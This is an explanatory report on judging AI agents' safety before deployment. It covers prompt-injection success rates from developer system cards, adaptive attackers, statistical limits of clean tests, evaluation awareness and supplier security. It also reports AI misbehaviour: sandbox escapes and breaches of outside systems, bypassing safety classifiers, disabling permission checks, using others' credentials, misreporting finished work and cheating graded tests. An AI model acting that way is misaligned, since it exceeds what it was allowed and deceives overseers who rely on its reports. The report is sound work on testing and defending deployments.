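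| Model and source | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, June card | 0% / 0% | 0.43% / 0.32% | 5.9% / 0% |
| Opus 4.8, June card | 7.03% / 2.09% | 7.14% / 5.11% | 31.5% / 0.08% |
| Mythos 5, June card | 0.45% / 0.41% | 0.82% / 0.46% | 29.7% / 0% |
| Opus 5, its own card | 0.56% / 0.18% | 0.54% / 0.25% | 3.70% / 0% |
| Opus 5, September card | 2.68% / 0.39% | 0.18% / 0.18% | 2.09% / 0% |
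| Fable 5, September card | 9.70% / 2.42% | 2.50% / 1.93% | 6.04% / 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1, September card | 9.26% / 2.05% | 0.07% / 0.07% | 2.64% / 0% |

A newer model can be less robust than its predecessor. Mythos Preview resisted every coding attack, while its successor, Mythos 5, did slightly worse against coding attacks and much worse against browser attacks. Small differences can also be due to chance. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 11 coding scenarios with safeguards on and 8 with safeguards off, a difference that Anthropic found was not statistically significant.

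The zeros in the browser column for the June card came from updated safeguards that Anthropic was "planning to deploy". With the safeguards deployed at the time, 6.5% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, in 25 of 129 scenarios. A buyer would have had to ask which safeguards were running. Anthropic also describes its probes and auto mode as features of its own products, so a company that builds its own email assistant through the API may not get either.

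The clearest figures on repeated attempts come from Gray Swan's benchmark. On a set of 1,130 attacks, Anthropic reported success rates against Opus 5 of 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% for an attacker with 15 attempts. The September card uses a larger set of 1,804 attacks, on which Opus 5's rates are 0.4% and 4.8%. The increase is most likely due to the nine new scenarios and several hundred new attacks. Fable 5.1 did better on the larger set, at 0.1% and 1.0%.

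Fable 5.1's attack success rates by surface are more useful to a buyer than its overall score. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 4.1% chance of succeeding in a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when the agent worked through tools. An email assistant that fetches messages through an API most resembles the tool-use test. If it clicks through a webmail page instead, the 4.1% rate is the better guide, and an attacker can easily send 15 emails.

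Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks after publishing those rates. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Given what happened between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, a buyer shouldn't assume that the old rates apply to Fable 5.2, and needs to look up the new card's rates for the same surface, number of attempts and safeguard setting.

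### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

Gray Swan's benchmark replays stored attacks, which makes it easy to repeat and lets readers compare models, but stored attacks become less effective as developers improve their models. Anthropic dropped an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. In June, Mythos 5 achieved the best result Anthropic had yet seen on that older benchmark, with a 4.8% success rate for an attacker who had 100 attempts. In the same card, however, Mythos 5 failed 29.7% of the time against browser attacks by professional red-teamers.

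In *The attacker moves second* (2025), a preprint that Anthropic cites in its cards, Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They tuned their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human effort. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Real attackers can also study a defence before choosing a method, so a low attack success rate in tests that use only existing attacks is weak evidence that a defence works.

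Opus 5's results against Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, also worsened between two system cards. Shade refines its attacks by search and reinforcement learning, with some human help. In Opus 5's own card, it succeeded in 0.56% of coding attempts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on a more diverse set of attacks. In the September card, this version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and in all 40 scenarios. Probes cut the rate to 18.21% of attempts, but Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

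Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model, with some justification. Gray Swan trains Shade on the same 40 scenarios that it later uses for the test, whereas real attackers rarely have a copy of the deployment to practise on and risk detection more with each attempt. But the original Shade was at a disadvantage, because it was trained on earlier Claude models and then run unchanged against the new ones. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 might have succeeded more than 0.56% of the time, even with the older methods.

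The browser test has the same weakness. Anthropic's testers generated the attacks for the September card against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to later models. In earlier cards, Anthropic also reported on a live bug bounty in which people attacked its newest model directly. It was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card, so buyers had no bounty results for Opus 5 on release day.

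### When a misuse safeguard lets the attack through

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, yet the original Shade succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts against Mythos 5 and 9.70% against Fable 5. Most of the difference comes from Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, which the coding scenarios triggered, sending requests to Opus 4.8, a model that is easier to attack. Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests in this test that got a valid response, so Fable 5's figure almost entirely reflects attacks on Opus 4.8.

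The effect is clearest with Fable 5.1. The original Shade's attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time when the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered in Fable 5.1's place, and never in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The stronger Shade succeeded in 56.87% of all attempts, but in none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. About 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, so nearly nine in ten of those attacks must have succeeded. Probes reduced the overall success rate to 12.80%, but at least one attack still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

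These results make the fallback from a strong model to a weaker one a practical concern, at least for coding agents, where it was only theoretical when Fable 5 came out. They don't show that attackers trigger the classifier on purpose. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

The fallback's effect also varies by surface. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded at nearly the same rate with the fallback (one success in 1,653 runs) as without it (four in 5,471). In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came through fallback responses, although the fallback handled only about 16% of attempts. An email assistant would rarely set off a cybersecurity classifier in normal work, but a planted instruction might. At Fable 5's launch, the fallback was automatic in Anthropic's own apps and off by default in its main programming interface, so the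 deployer has to check its own configuration to know which rate applies.

### Comparing developers

On the set of 1,130 attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the September card, the figure is 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. The gaps are large, but Anthropic published the figures, and some of the conditions differed.

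Gray Swan collected the benchmark's attacks in public competitions, where people tailor their attacks to the models being tested. Those models therefore tend to do worse on the benchmark. Anthropic marked Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable for this reason, and later reported results only for models that the competitions hadn't targeted. Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model, wasn't tested on the graphical-interface scenarios, where most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred, so its overall score can't be compared with the others.

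Safeguards also differed, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection but reached other developers' models through their public services, which may include such protections. Any such protections would favour Anthropic's competitors, so they can't explain a tenfold gap in Anthropic's favour, and its lead on this benchmark is probably real. But the lead is against stored attacks, and the September card gives results for the stronger Shade on Claude models only.

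Comparisons between separate system cards are much weaker. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, published in April, covered prompt injection in one section, on known attacks against the connectors that link the model to outside services. OpenAI reported a robustness score, where higher is better, whereas Anthropic reports attack success, where lower is better. The scores can be converted by subtraction, but the attacks behind them may not be equally hard.

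No attack email succeeded in OpenAI's later tests of its email agents, while Fable 5.1's result in the browser was 2.64%. These results don't prove that OpenAI's agents are safer, because the agents, attackers, surfaces and safeguards were all different. Anthropic's June and September browser results aren't directly comparable either, because the June test had 129 environments and the September test had 110. Fable 5's 6.04% in September therefore doesn't show that it became five times as robust as its twin Mythos 5 had been in June.

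### Harm without an attacker

An agent can do damage even when nobody is attacking it. To test for this, developers give it a legitimate task with an obstacle, such as a missing permission or a file that would be convenient to delete, and check whether it stops to ask or works around the obstacle. OpenAI tested Astra this way in simulated office work. Scorers have to check what the agent did as well as what it reported, because it may report finishing the task without saying how.

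Anthropic reported in the Fable 5 card that the underlying model occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, at a somewhat higher rate than Opus 4.8. During early internal use, it sometimes interpreted users' permissions far too broadly. In test environments, it probed the limits of its sandbox, the sealed-off area it was supposed to work in, when the task didn't strictly require it. In some of these cases, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it represented the action as a violation while taking it. A deployer should therefore be wary of relying on an instruction such as "do not exceed your permissions".

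The card also lists failures from everyday engineering work at Anthropic. In one, the model reported that a production release was healthy without checking properly. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. An email assistant would be doing much the same thing if it claimed an employee had approved a refund.

Related problems turned up in later models. An early version of Opus 5 guessed passwords after someone accidentally logged it out of a service. While training Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that some practice environments had inadvertently rewarded guessing credentials, and that the behavior had spread to other environments. It removed the faulty environments from future training runs. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 worked around safety classifiers and, very rarely, launched other agents with permission checks disabled.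 This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, or fewer than 100 per million, but a busy deployment can produce a million responses fairly quickly.

Developers' own tests miss some of this behaviour. An outside partner saw Fable 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to access, and then found that Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. It acknowledged that external evaluators had caught this and other recent cases that its internal evaluations missed, and that its automated audit has limited coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together.

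Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes new test scenarios with longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. It reports that the model is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. The contents list of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a detailed review of the latest card, includes tests for sandbox escapes and for publishing harmful content to public software registries. These tests are more specific than a general alignment score, and a deployer can match them to the permissions it plans to grant.

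### Incidents during the tests themselves

Some of the most serious known cases occurred while developers were testing for something else. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during one such test its models had escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and breached Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

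Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident that the review had missed. It occurred in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It found no further cases of similar or worse severity. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported an incident in its own testing of Mythos 5.

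All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built, with the production cyber safeguards off, so a buyer can't use them to estimate how often a customer-service agent would break into a system. But they are relevant to how a deployer should limit an agent, because the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A company that wants to keep its email assistant away from outside systems should block the connection itself and test that the block works.

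## How far a test result carries over to production

A block on a network connection either works or it doesn't, so a few attempts are usually enough to test it. A model, however, can handle the same email correctly 50 times and get it wrong the next time. A test with no failures therefore only limits how high the model's failure rate can be, and that limit is often higher than buyers expect.

### What a clean test can rule out

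Suppose a deployer sends the email assistant 200 hostile messages and it resists them all. Let p be the true chance that it fails on any one message. If the trials are independent and p stays constant, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Under this "rule of three", a tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. For 200 trials the bound is 1.5%, so the assistant might still fail on 15 of the next 1,000 hostile messages.

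The same arithmetic applies when developers report zero successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which is consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios. OpenAI's test of its email agents looks much stronger, because all 16,600 attacks failed, giving a bound of about 0.02%. But one program wrote all the emails, and they were spread over only 100 runs. If emails within a run tend to succeed or fail together, the number of runs is a better count of independent trials, and the bound rises to 3%.

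To support a claim of at most one failure in 100,000, a deployer would need 300,000 trials without a failure. If each trial took a minute, one copy of the assistant would finish them in about seven months, and 100 copies would finish in a little over two days. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 trials.

Engineers who build safety-critical software ran into this limit decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing should give it only even odds of lasting as long again. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and on this reasoning an observer would need to watch a billion failure-free hours for even odds of a billion more. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached a similar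 conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if the probability of failure is one in a billion per ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running at once would take an expected 114 years to produce a single failure.

An email assistant doesn't need to be that reliable and is easier to test. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can demonstrate very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. They add that someone must check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

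Littlewood and Strigini (2011) pointed out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible, but had moved the doubt to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the mechanism that decides whether an answer is correct. For a language model, the oracle is often another language model. If it misses half of the failures, the true bound on the failure rate is twice what the rule of three gives.

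A supplier's good record is limited evidence that its next release will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate the chance that the next product succeeds, after n successes and no failures, as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five good releases in a row would give the sixth an 86% chance, and only if it resembles the others. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the program. So if a developer changes a classifier, a deployer can't simply add the clean trials it counted before the change to those it runs afterwards.

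### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.2%, roughly Opus 5's single-attempt rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker who uses 1,000 hostile documents has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

Test results often differ greatly from this formula's predictions. Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives success rates for single and repeated attempts on several surfaces. The table compares some of these rates, all measured without safeguards and with thinking on, to the predicted rates.

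| Model and surface | Success rate per attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding | 18.3% | 200 | over 99.9% | 70.0% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | about 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.5, browser | 6.40% | 10 | about 48% | 18.8% |
| Opus 4.6, browser | 0.29% | 10 | 2.9% | 2.1% |

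The formula overestimates every time, most likely because the scenarios differ in difficulty. Opus 4.6's 78.6% probably comes from 14 scenarios. Suppose three of them resisted every attack and 22.7% of attacks succeeded in each of the other 11. The average over all 14 would be 17.8%, as Anthropic measured, and an attacker with 200 attempts at each would break only those 11, or 78.6%. The real success rates are surely less uniform, but whenever scenarios vary in difficulty, most successes come from the easy ones, and further attempts on the hard ones achieve little.

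This is only partly good news for a deployer, whose assistant is like one scenario rather than an average of 14. If it resembles the easy scenarios in this example, 20 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success, but 200 attempts might all fail if it resembles the hard ones. An attacker can find the easy targets by trying many companies, then return to those where something worked.

Independence also fails when an attacker sends one message to 1,000 inboxes that all use the same model. A 0.2% success rate could mean that every message has a small chance of working in each inbox, or that nearly all messages fail and a rare one works almost every time. The expected number of compromised inboxes is two in both cases, but in the second the attacker usually compromises none and occasionally compromises nearly all. This matters more to a cloud supplier or an insurer with many customers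 on one model than to any single deployer.

Stacked safeguards can also let through more attacks than their separate test results suggest. If a model misses 2% of attacks and a classifier misses 10%, only 0.2% will pass both, provided the two fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain why they may not, using programs that separate teams write for the same task. Even when the teams work independently, the programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Similarly, an email that a model mistakes for a genuine request may well get past the classifier too.

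### Differences between the test and the job

Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. Test results predict later performance only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. For example, the customers in a developer's simulated office may write quite differently from real ones.

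The UK AI Security Institute compared real users with simulated ones in a study of whether models disclose that they are AI when asked. In ambiguous situations, only 31% of people asked directly, and their questions were far more varied than machine-written ones. Across 17 text models and six speech models, the phrasing and context of the question affected disclosure more than the choice of model did. A single instruction to suppress disclosure reduced even the best models' disclosure rates to below 30%. A deployer's own instructions could therefore matter more than the model comparison it relied on when buying.

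The tested version may also differ from the one on sale. Developers test snapshots from different points in training, and they test "helpful-only" versions without safeguards to measure what a model could do in the worst case. Anthropic writes that the results in the Opus 5 card come from the final snapshot with safeguards unless otherwise specified, so a buyer should look for the exceptions.

Testers can also miss some of what a model or an attacker can do, as Gray Swan's results with weaker and stronger attackers showed. Anthropic warns of a similar problem in its searches for harmful behaviour. Its researchers tailor scenarios to the models they are working with, so a lower rate of harmful behaviour in another model may only mean that they didn't find the scenario that would trigger it.

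Some differences between testing and production make a test harsher than real use. Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in deployment than in its computer-use test, partly because the test scenarios are simpler and the agent can always find the planted text. That is plausible for an ordinary inbox but less so for a bank's, where an attacker would have good reason to make the effort.

### When the model notices the test

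Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, the result will overstate how well it behaves in production.

Anthropic declined to report in full on one set of test scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind. The scenarios were designed to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a financial crime. Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised the test when it didn't write so (Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, quoted in Willison, 2025).

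Later system cards show that the problem has persisted. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested moderately affected Opus 4.6's behaviour, mainly its willingness to cooperate with misuse or harmful instructions, but judged that its other evidence, including real pilot use, was enough to reveal important problems. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had.

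Researchers can examine the effect of test awareness more directly by suppressing the internal activity that represents "this is a test". *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview, reports that this made the model cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The size of the change is hard to interpret because suppressing part of a model's activity may have other effects. Still, the direction of the change suggests that buyers should be most cautious about refusal rates for harmful requests measured in tests.

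*Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, a small independent study of six models, found that test-like wording in a prompt predicted changes in refusals better than anything the models wrote about being tested, so reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to check for such changes. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) examines another possible clue that a model is being tested. Many jailbreak and alignment tests insert or edit messages that the model supposedly wrote earlier, and a model that notices the tampering could undermine the test.

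A model may also react to who seems to be using it. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, published by the research group Transluce in August 2026, tested Claude with 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 members of the general population. The researchers put each user's name, email address and occupation where Claude Code would normally hold them. They ran four tasks of about 100 items each, using the same items for every user. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade another answer and respond to a borderline request.

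The average effects were small. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident about solving hard problems. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effects were much larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, it was suspicious 14 points more often and gave substantive help 13 points less often. Claude's rate of outright refusal hardly changed on average for the well-known group.

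In a smaller comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 models gave "Askell" lower confidence estimates than they gave ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. The models seldom mentioned the user in their reasoning. In the main Claude runs, a second model judged the transcripts and found explicit references to the user's identity in 0.84% of trials and to being tested in 1.5%. The change in confidence remained when the researchers switched reasoning off.

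The study mostly measured what models said about themselves and how they responded to fixed prompts, not how well they did important work. The researchers also chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. Several tasks that were more objective, including one on spotting cheating in transcripts, had shown no effect. So the study gives an ordinary company little reason to think that its customers will get worse service because of their names.

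Testers have reason to be careful about the accounts they use. When Zhong and colleagues described invented Anthropic employees as people who test Claude for misaligned behaviour, Claude's confidence fell and it reasoned more often. For some of these users, it discussed the evaluation in 48% of responses. An auditor who logs in to Claude Code with a work email address may give the model the same kind of hint. A deployer can reduce the problem by testing with ordinary staff accounts, its real company domain and realistic files.

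### When the model cheats on the test

A score can also be unreliable because the model finds a way to pass without doing the task. METR (2026) found this in June when it measured the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

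METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts. METR normally counts them as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. This interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

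The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so the tests could provide little information about tasks of that length. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities.

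METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved. If OpenAI's monitoring catches this sort of cheating, it would probably catch more serious tendencies too. But METR would be more worried if a future model appeared much better behaved, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Testers can't determine whether it has before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

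If a test of the email assistant counts every case marked "resolved" as a success, the assistant can score well by marking cases resolved whether or not it has resolved them. The deployer needs to decide before the test what counts as cheating, and afterward to read a sample of the successes as well as the failures.

### What tests can still support

Buyers seldom need an exact failure rate, though. To choose between two models, a company mainly needs to know which one fails less often under the same conditions, and errors that affect both models equally don't change the ranking. Opus 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's coding and browser tests by margins too large to attribute to chance. Rankings are less dependable when results are close. In the computer-use test with extended thinking off, Sonnet 4.5 failed slightly less often than Opus 4.6 against a single attempt (19.0% to 20.0%) but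 slightly more often against 200 attempts (92.9% to 85.7%).

Testing is also good at finding faults, because a single failure shows that a fault exists. During internal use of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff asked it to submit code to GitHub, a code-sharing service, but didn't give it a login. It searched for credentials, found a colleague's misplaced access token and used it, although it had identified the token as someone else's. A company can remove stray credentials from every machine an agent can reach without first estimating how often this happens.

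A modest test result is often most useful for deciding what the system may do. The 1.5% bound from 200 clean trials may be low enough for drafts that a person reads before sending, but far too high for refunds that go out automatically. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to specify what it covers. For example, "the email assistant is secure" is too vague to test, but ordinary software can enforce a rule that the assistant sends mail only to the address in the customer's record, whatever the model outputs.

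Not everyone in software safety accepts failure rates as a basis for such decisions. Littlewood and Strigini report that some respected practitioners think it infeasible to quantify design faults and believe that trying to do so invites self-delusion. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He argues that where it is possible, a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. His argument seems right for an email assistant, which does the same kind of task thousands of times and leaves a record of each, but it is much harder to defend for an agent that runs one long, unusual project a month.

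Littlewood and Strigini also suggest setting less strict requirements at the start of a system's working life when nobody can validate it in advance. They want organisations to treat this openly as a decision about acceptable risk instead of stretching the technical evidence. For the assistant, this could mean a small group of customers, a daily message limit and a manager's written acceptance of the likely number of errors.

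### Shadow operation and samples of real use

In shadow operation, the new system receives real work but nobody acts on its output. For example, an assistant drafts a reply to each incoming customer email, staff answer the customer as usual, and reviewers compare the two replies. Because the emails, customer records and instructions are all real, this removes many of the differences between testing and production, and many of the clues a model could use to detect a test. At 1,000 emails a day, ten days without a serious error would put an upper bound of about 0.03% on the serious error rate, provided that the reviewers catch every serious error and those ten days are typical. Supporting a claim of at most one serious error in 100,000 emails would take 300 days without one, and the supplier might well replace the model before then.

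Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on real conversations in which older Claude models had behaved badly, generating five new responses per conversation from each model. Opus 4.6 misrepresented its completed work less often than Opus 4.5 did. But when Anthropic compared the two models in live use over a week in January, Opus 4.6 appeared to do so more often. Both comparisons used conversations that users had rated or classifiers had flagged, so neither shows how common the problem is in ordinary use. To estimate a failure rate, a deployer needs a random sample of conversations.

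Replay is also weaker for agents, because if the new model asks a question or uses a tool where the old one just answered, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits. Shadow operation has the same problem because the assistant's replies aren't sent to customers, so the test can't show how it would handle their responses.

Once the assistant is live, the deployer can sample its actions. Anthropic used Opus 4.5 to check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions during internal coding work. A random sample of that size will usually miss a failure that happens once, but if the same failure happens 20 times, the chance that the sample includes at least one case is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Reviewers still have to recognise the failure. For actions that would be disastrous even once, such as exporting the customer database, the deployer should check every case or withhold the permission.

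Real mail also contains few serious attacks, so weeks of clean operation are much better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about prompt injection. A deployer can partly make up for this by sending harmless attack emails to the live inbox from outside accounts, mixed in with normal mail, and counting how many the assistant obeys. If it obeys none of 300, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on the success rate of attacks of that kind.

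## Supplier security: model weights, infrastructure and certificates

A deployer can test its email assistant thoroughly without learning who else can read its customers' messages on the supplier's servers. Those messages pass through the developer's computers and often through a cloud host's. A break-in at either company could expose the messages or alter the model, and the assistant might still pass every test the deployer runs. Evidence about this risk has to come from the two companies or from someone they have allowed to inspect their systems.

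### What an attacker could steal or change

| Asset | If an attacker steals it | If an attacker changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The attacker can run the model without safeguards and practise attacks on it | The model may obey a hidden trigger while passing ordinary tests |
| Customer prompts and files | The deployer has a data breach | The assistant answers from false records |
| Training and update pipelines | A rival learns how the developer builds its models | One bad update reaches every customer |
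| Access credentials | The attacker can use the deployer's account, and perhaps its mailbox | The attacker can grant itself permissions and return later |

The theft of model weights mostly hurts the developer. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a US research organisation, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimated that a thief could run a stolen model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Customers are harmed less directly, because a thief can practise attacks on a private copy without limit and unobserved by the developer. Gray Swan's automated attacker did far better after longer training on its target scenarios, so attacks prepared on a stolen copy would probably work better against an email assistant that runs the same model.

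Tampering could do more harm to the customer than theft. Someone who can alter the weights or the training data could teach the model to forward mail whenever a particular phrase appears. A deployer's 300 test emails would almost certainly not contain that phrase.

Customer data is the most direct exposure, and a supplier can reduce that exposure by storing less data. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes them as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Under zero data retention, a supplier doesn't store prompts or answers after responding. This might suit a buyer whose contracts ruled out the 30-day retention that came with Fable 5. An intruder in the live system could still read messages as they arrived.

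Credentials need separate attention because an attacker who has them may not need the model. For instance, an attacker with a stolen mailbox token can read the inbox directly.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It sorted attackers into five groups by the resources behind a single operation and defined a security level (SL) to match each group. A company at SL3 should withstand the three groups with the fewest resources.

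| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
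| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The experts agreed much more about what weaker attackers can do than about what states can do, so the lower security levels have a firmer basis than SL4 and SL5. RAND also warns that it may have underestimated the threat, because most of the advanced state operations its interviewees knew of never became public.

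A customer-service inbox is more likely to attract criminals or a dishonest insider than a state's best hackers, so SL3 on RAND's scale is the most relevant level for most buyers. The scale covers only the theft of model weights. It excludes poisoned training data, and it excludes prompt injection unless the injection lets an attacker run code. A developer could protect its weights to SL5 and still leak a customer's emails from a badly configured logging server.

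SL5 is still a goal. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) adapts the US government's main catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, to the data centres where developers train and run frontier models. Its first version has 43 controls and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It focuses on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan.

### What developers say about their level, and who has checked

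In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard into effect. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and most insiders, but not states that target the company specifically. It was therefore close to RAND's SL3, though Anthropic wrote its own definition.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version requires protection against insiders and names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. This is not a claim that Anthropic itself has reached SL4, and buyers shouldn't accept it as one. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework similarly uses RAND's levels to recommend how well developers should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI describes its security programme by reference to ISO 27001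 and SOC 2, neither of which ranks attackers.

Anthropic's earlier standard committed it to resisting corporate espionage teams, including those at the cloud companies that host its model weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* questions whether Anthropic could meet even that standard, arguing that weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them.

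The general point is sound. Customers can reach Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights sit in several companies' data centres and are only as secure as the least secure of them. Hardware that keeps weights encrypted even while the model runs would weaken the argument, because the host's staff could not read the weights even with access to the machines. The critic infers the violation from what such attackers can generally do and presents no evidence of a theft.

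Outsiders have checked very little of this in public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers model weight security in its section on misalignment, which METR reviewed in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers with this kind of access can judge whether an argument is sound, but they can't test security controls, such as whether a former employee's password has been disabled.

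The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says the companies' actual security levels are not public and offers only a personal estimate. A buyer should therefore treat any level a salesperson quotes as unverified, and ask who tested it and when.

### What the main certificates examine

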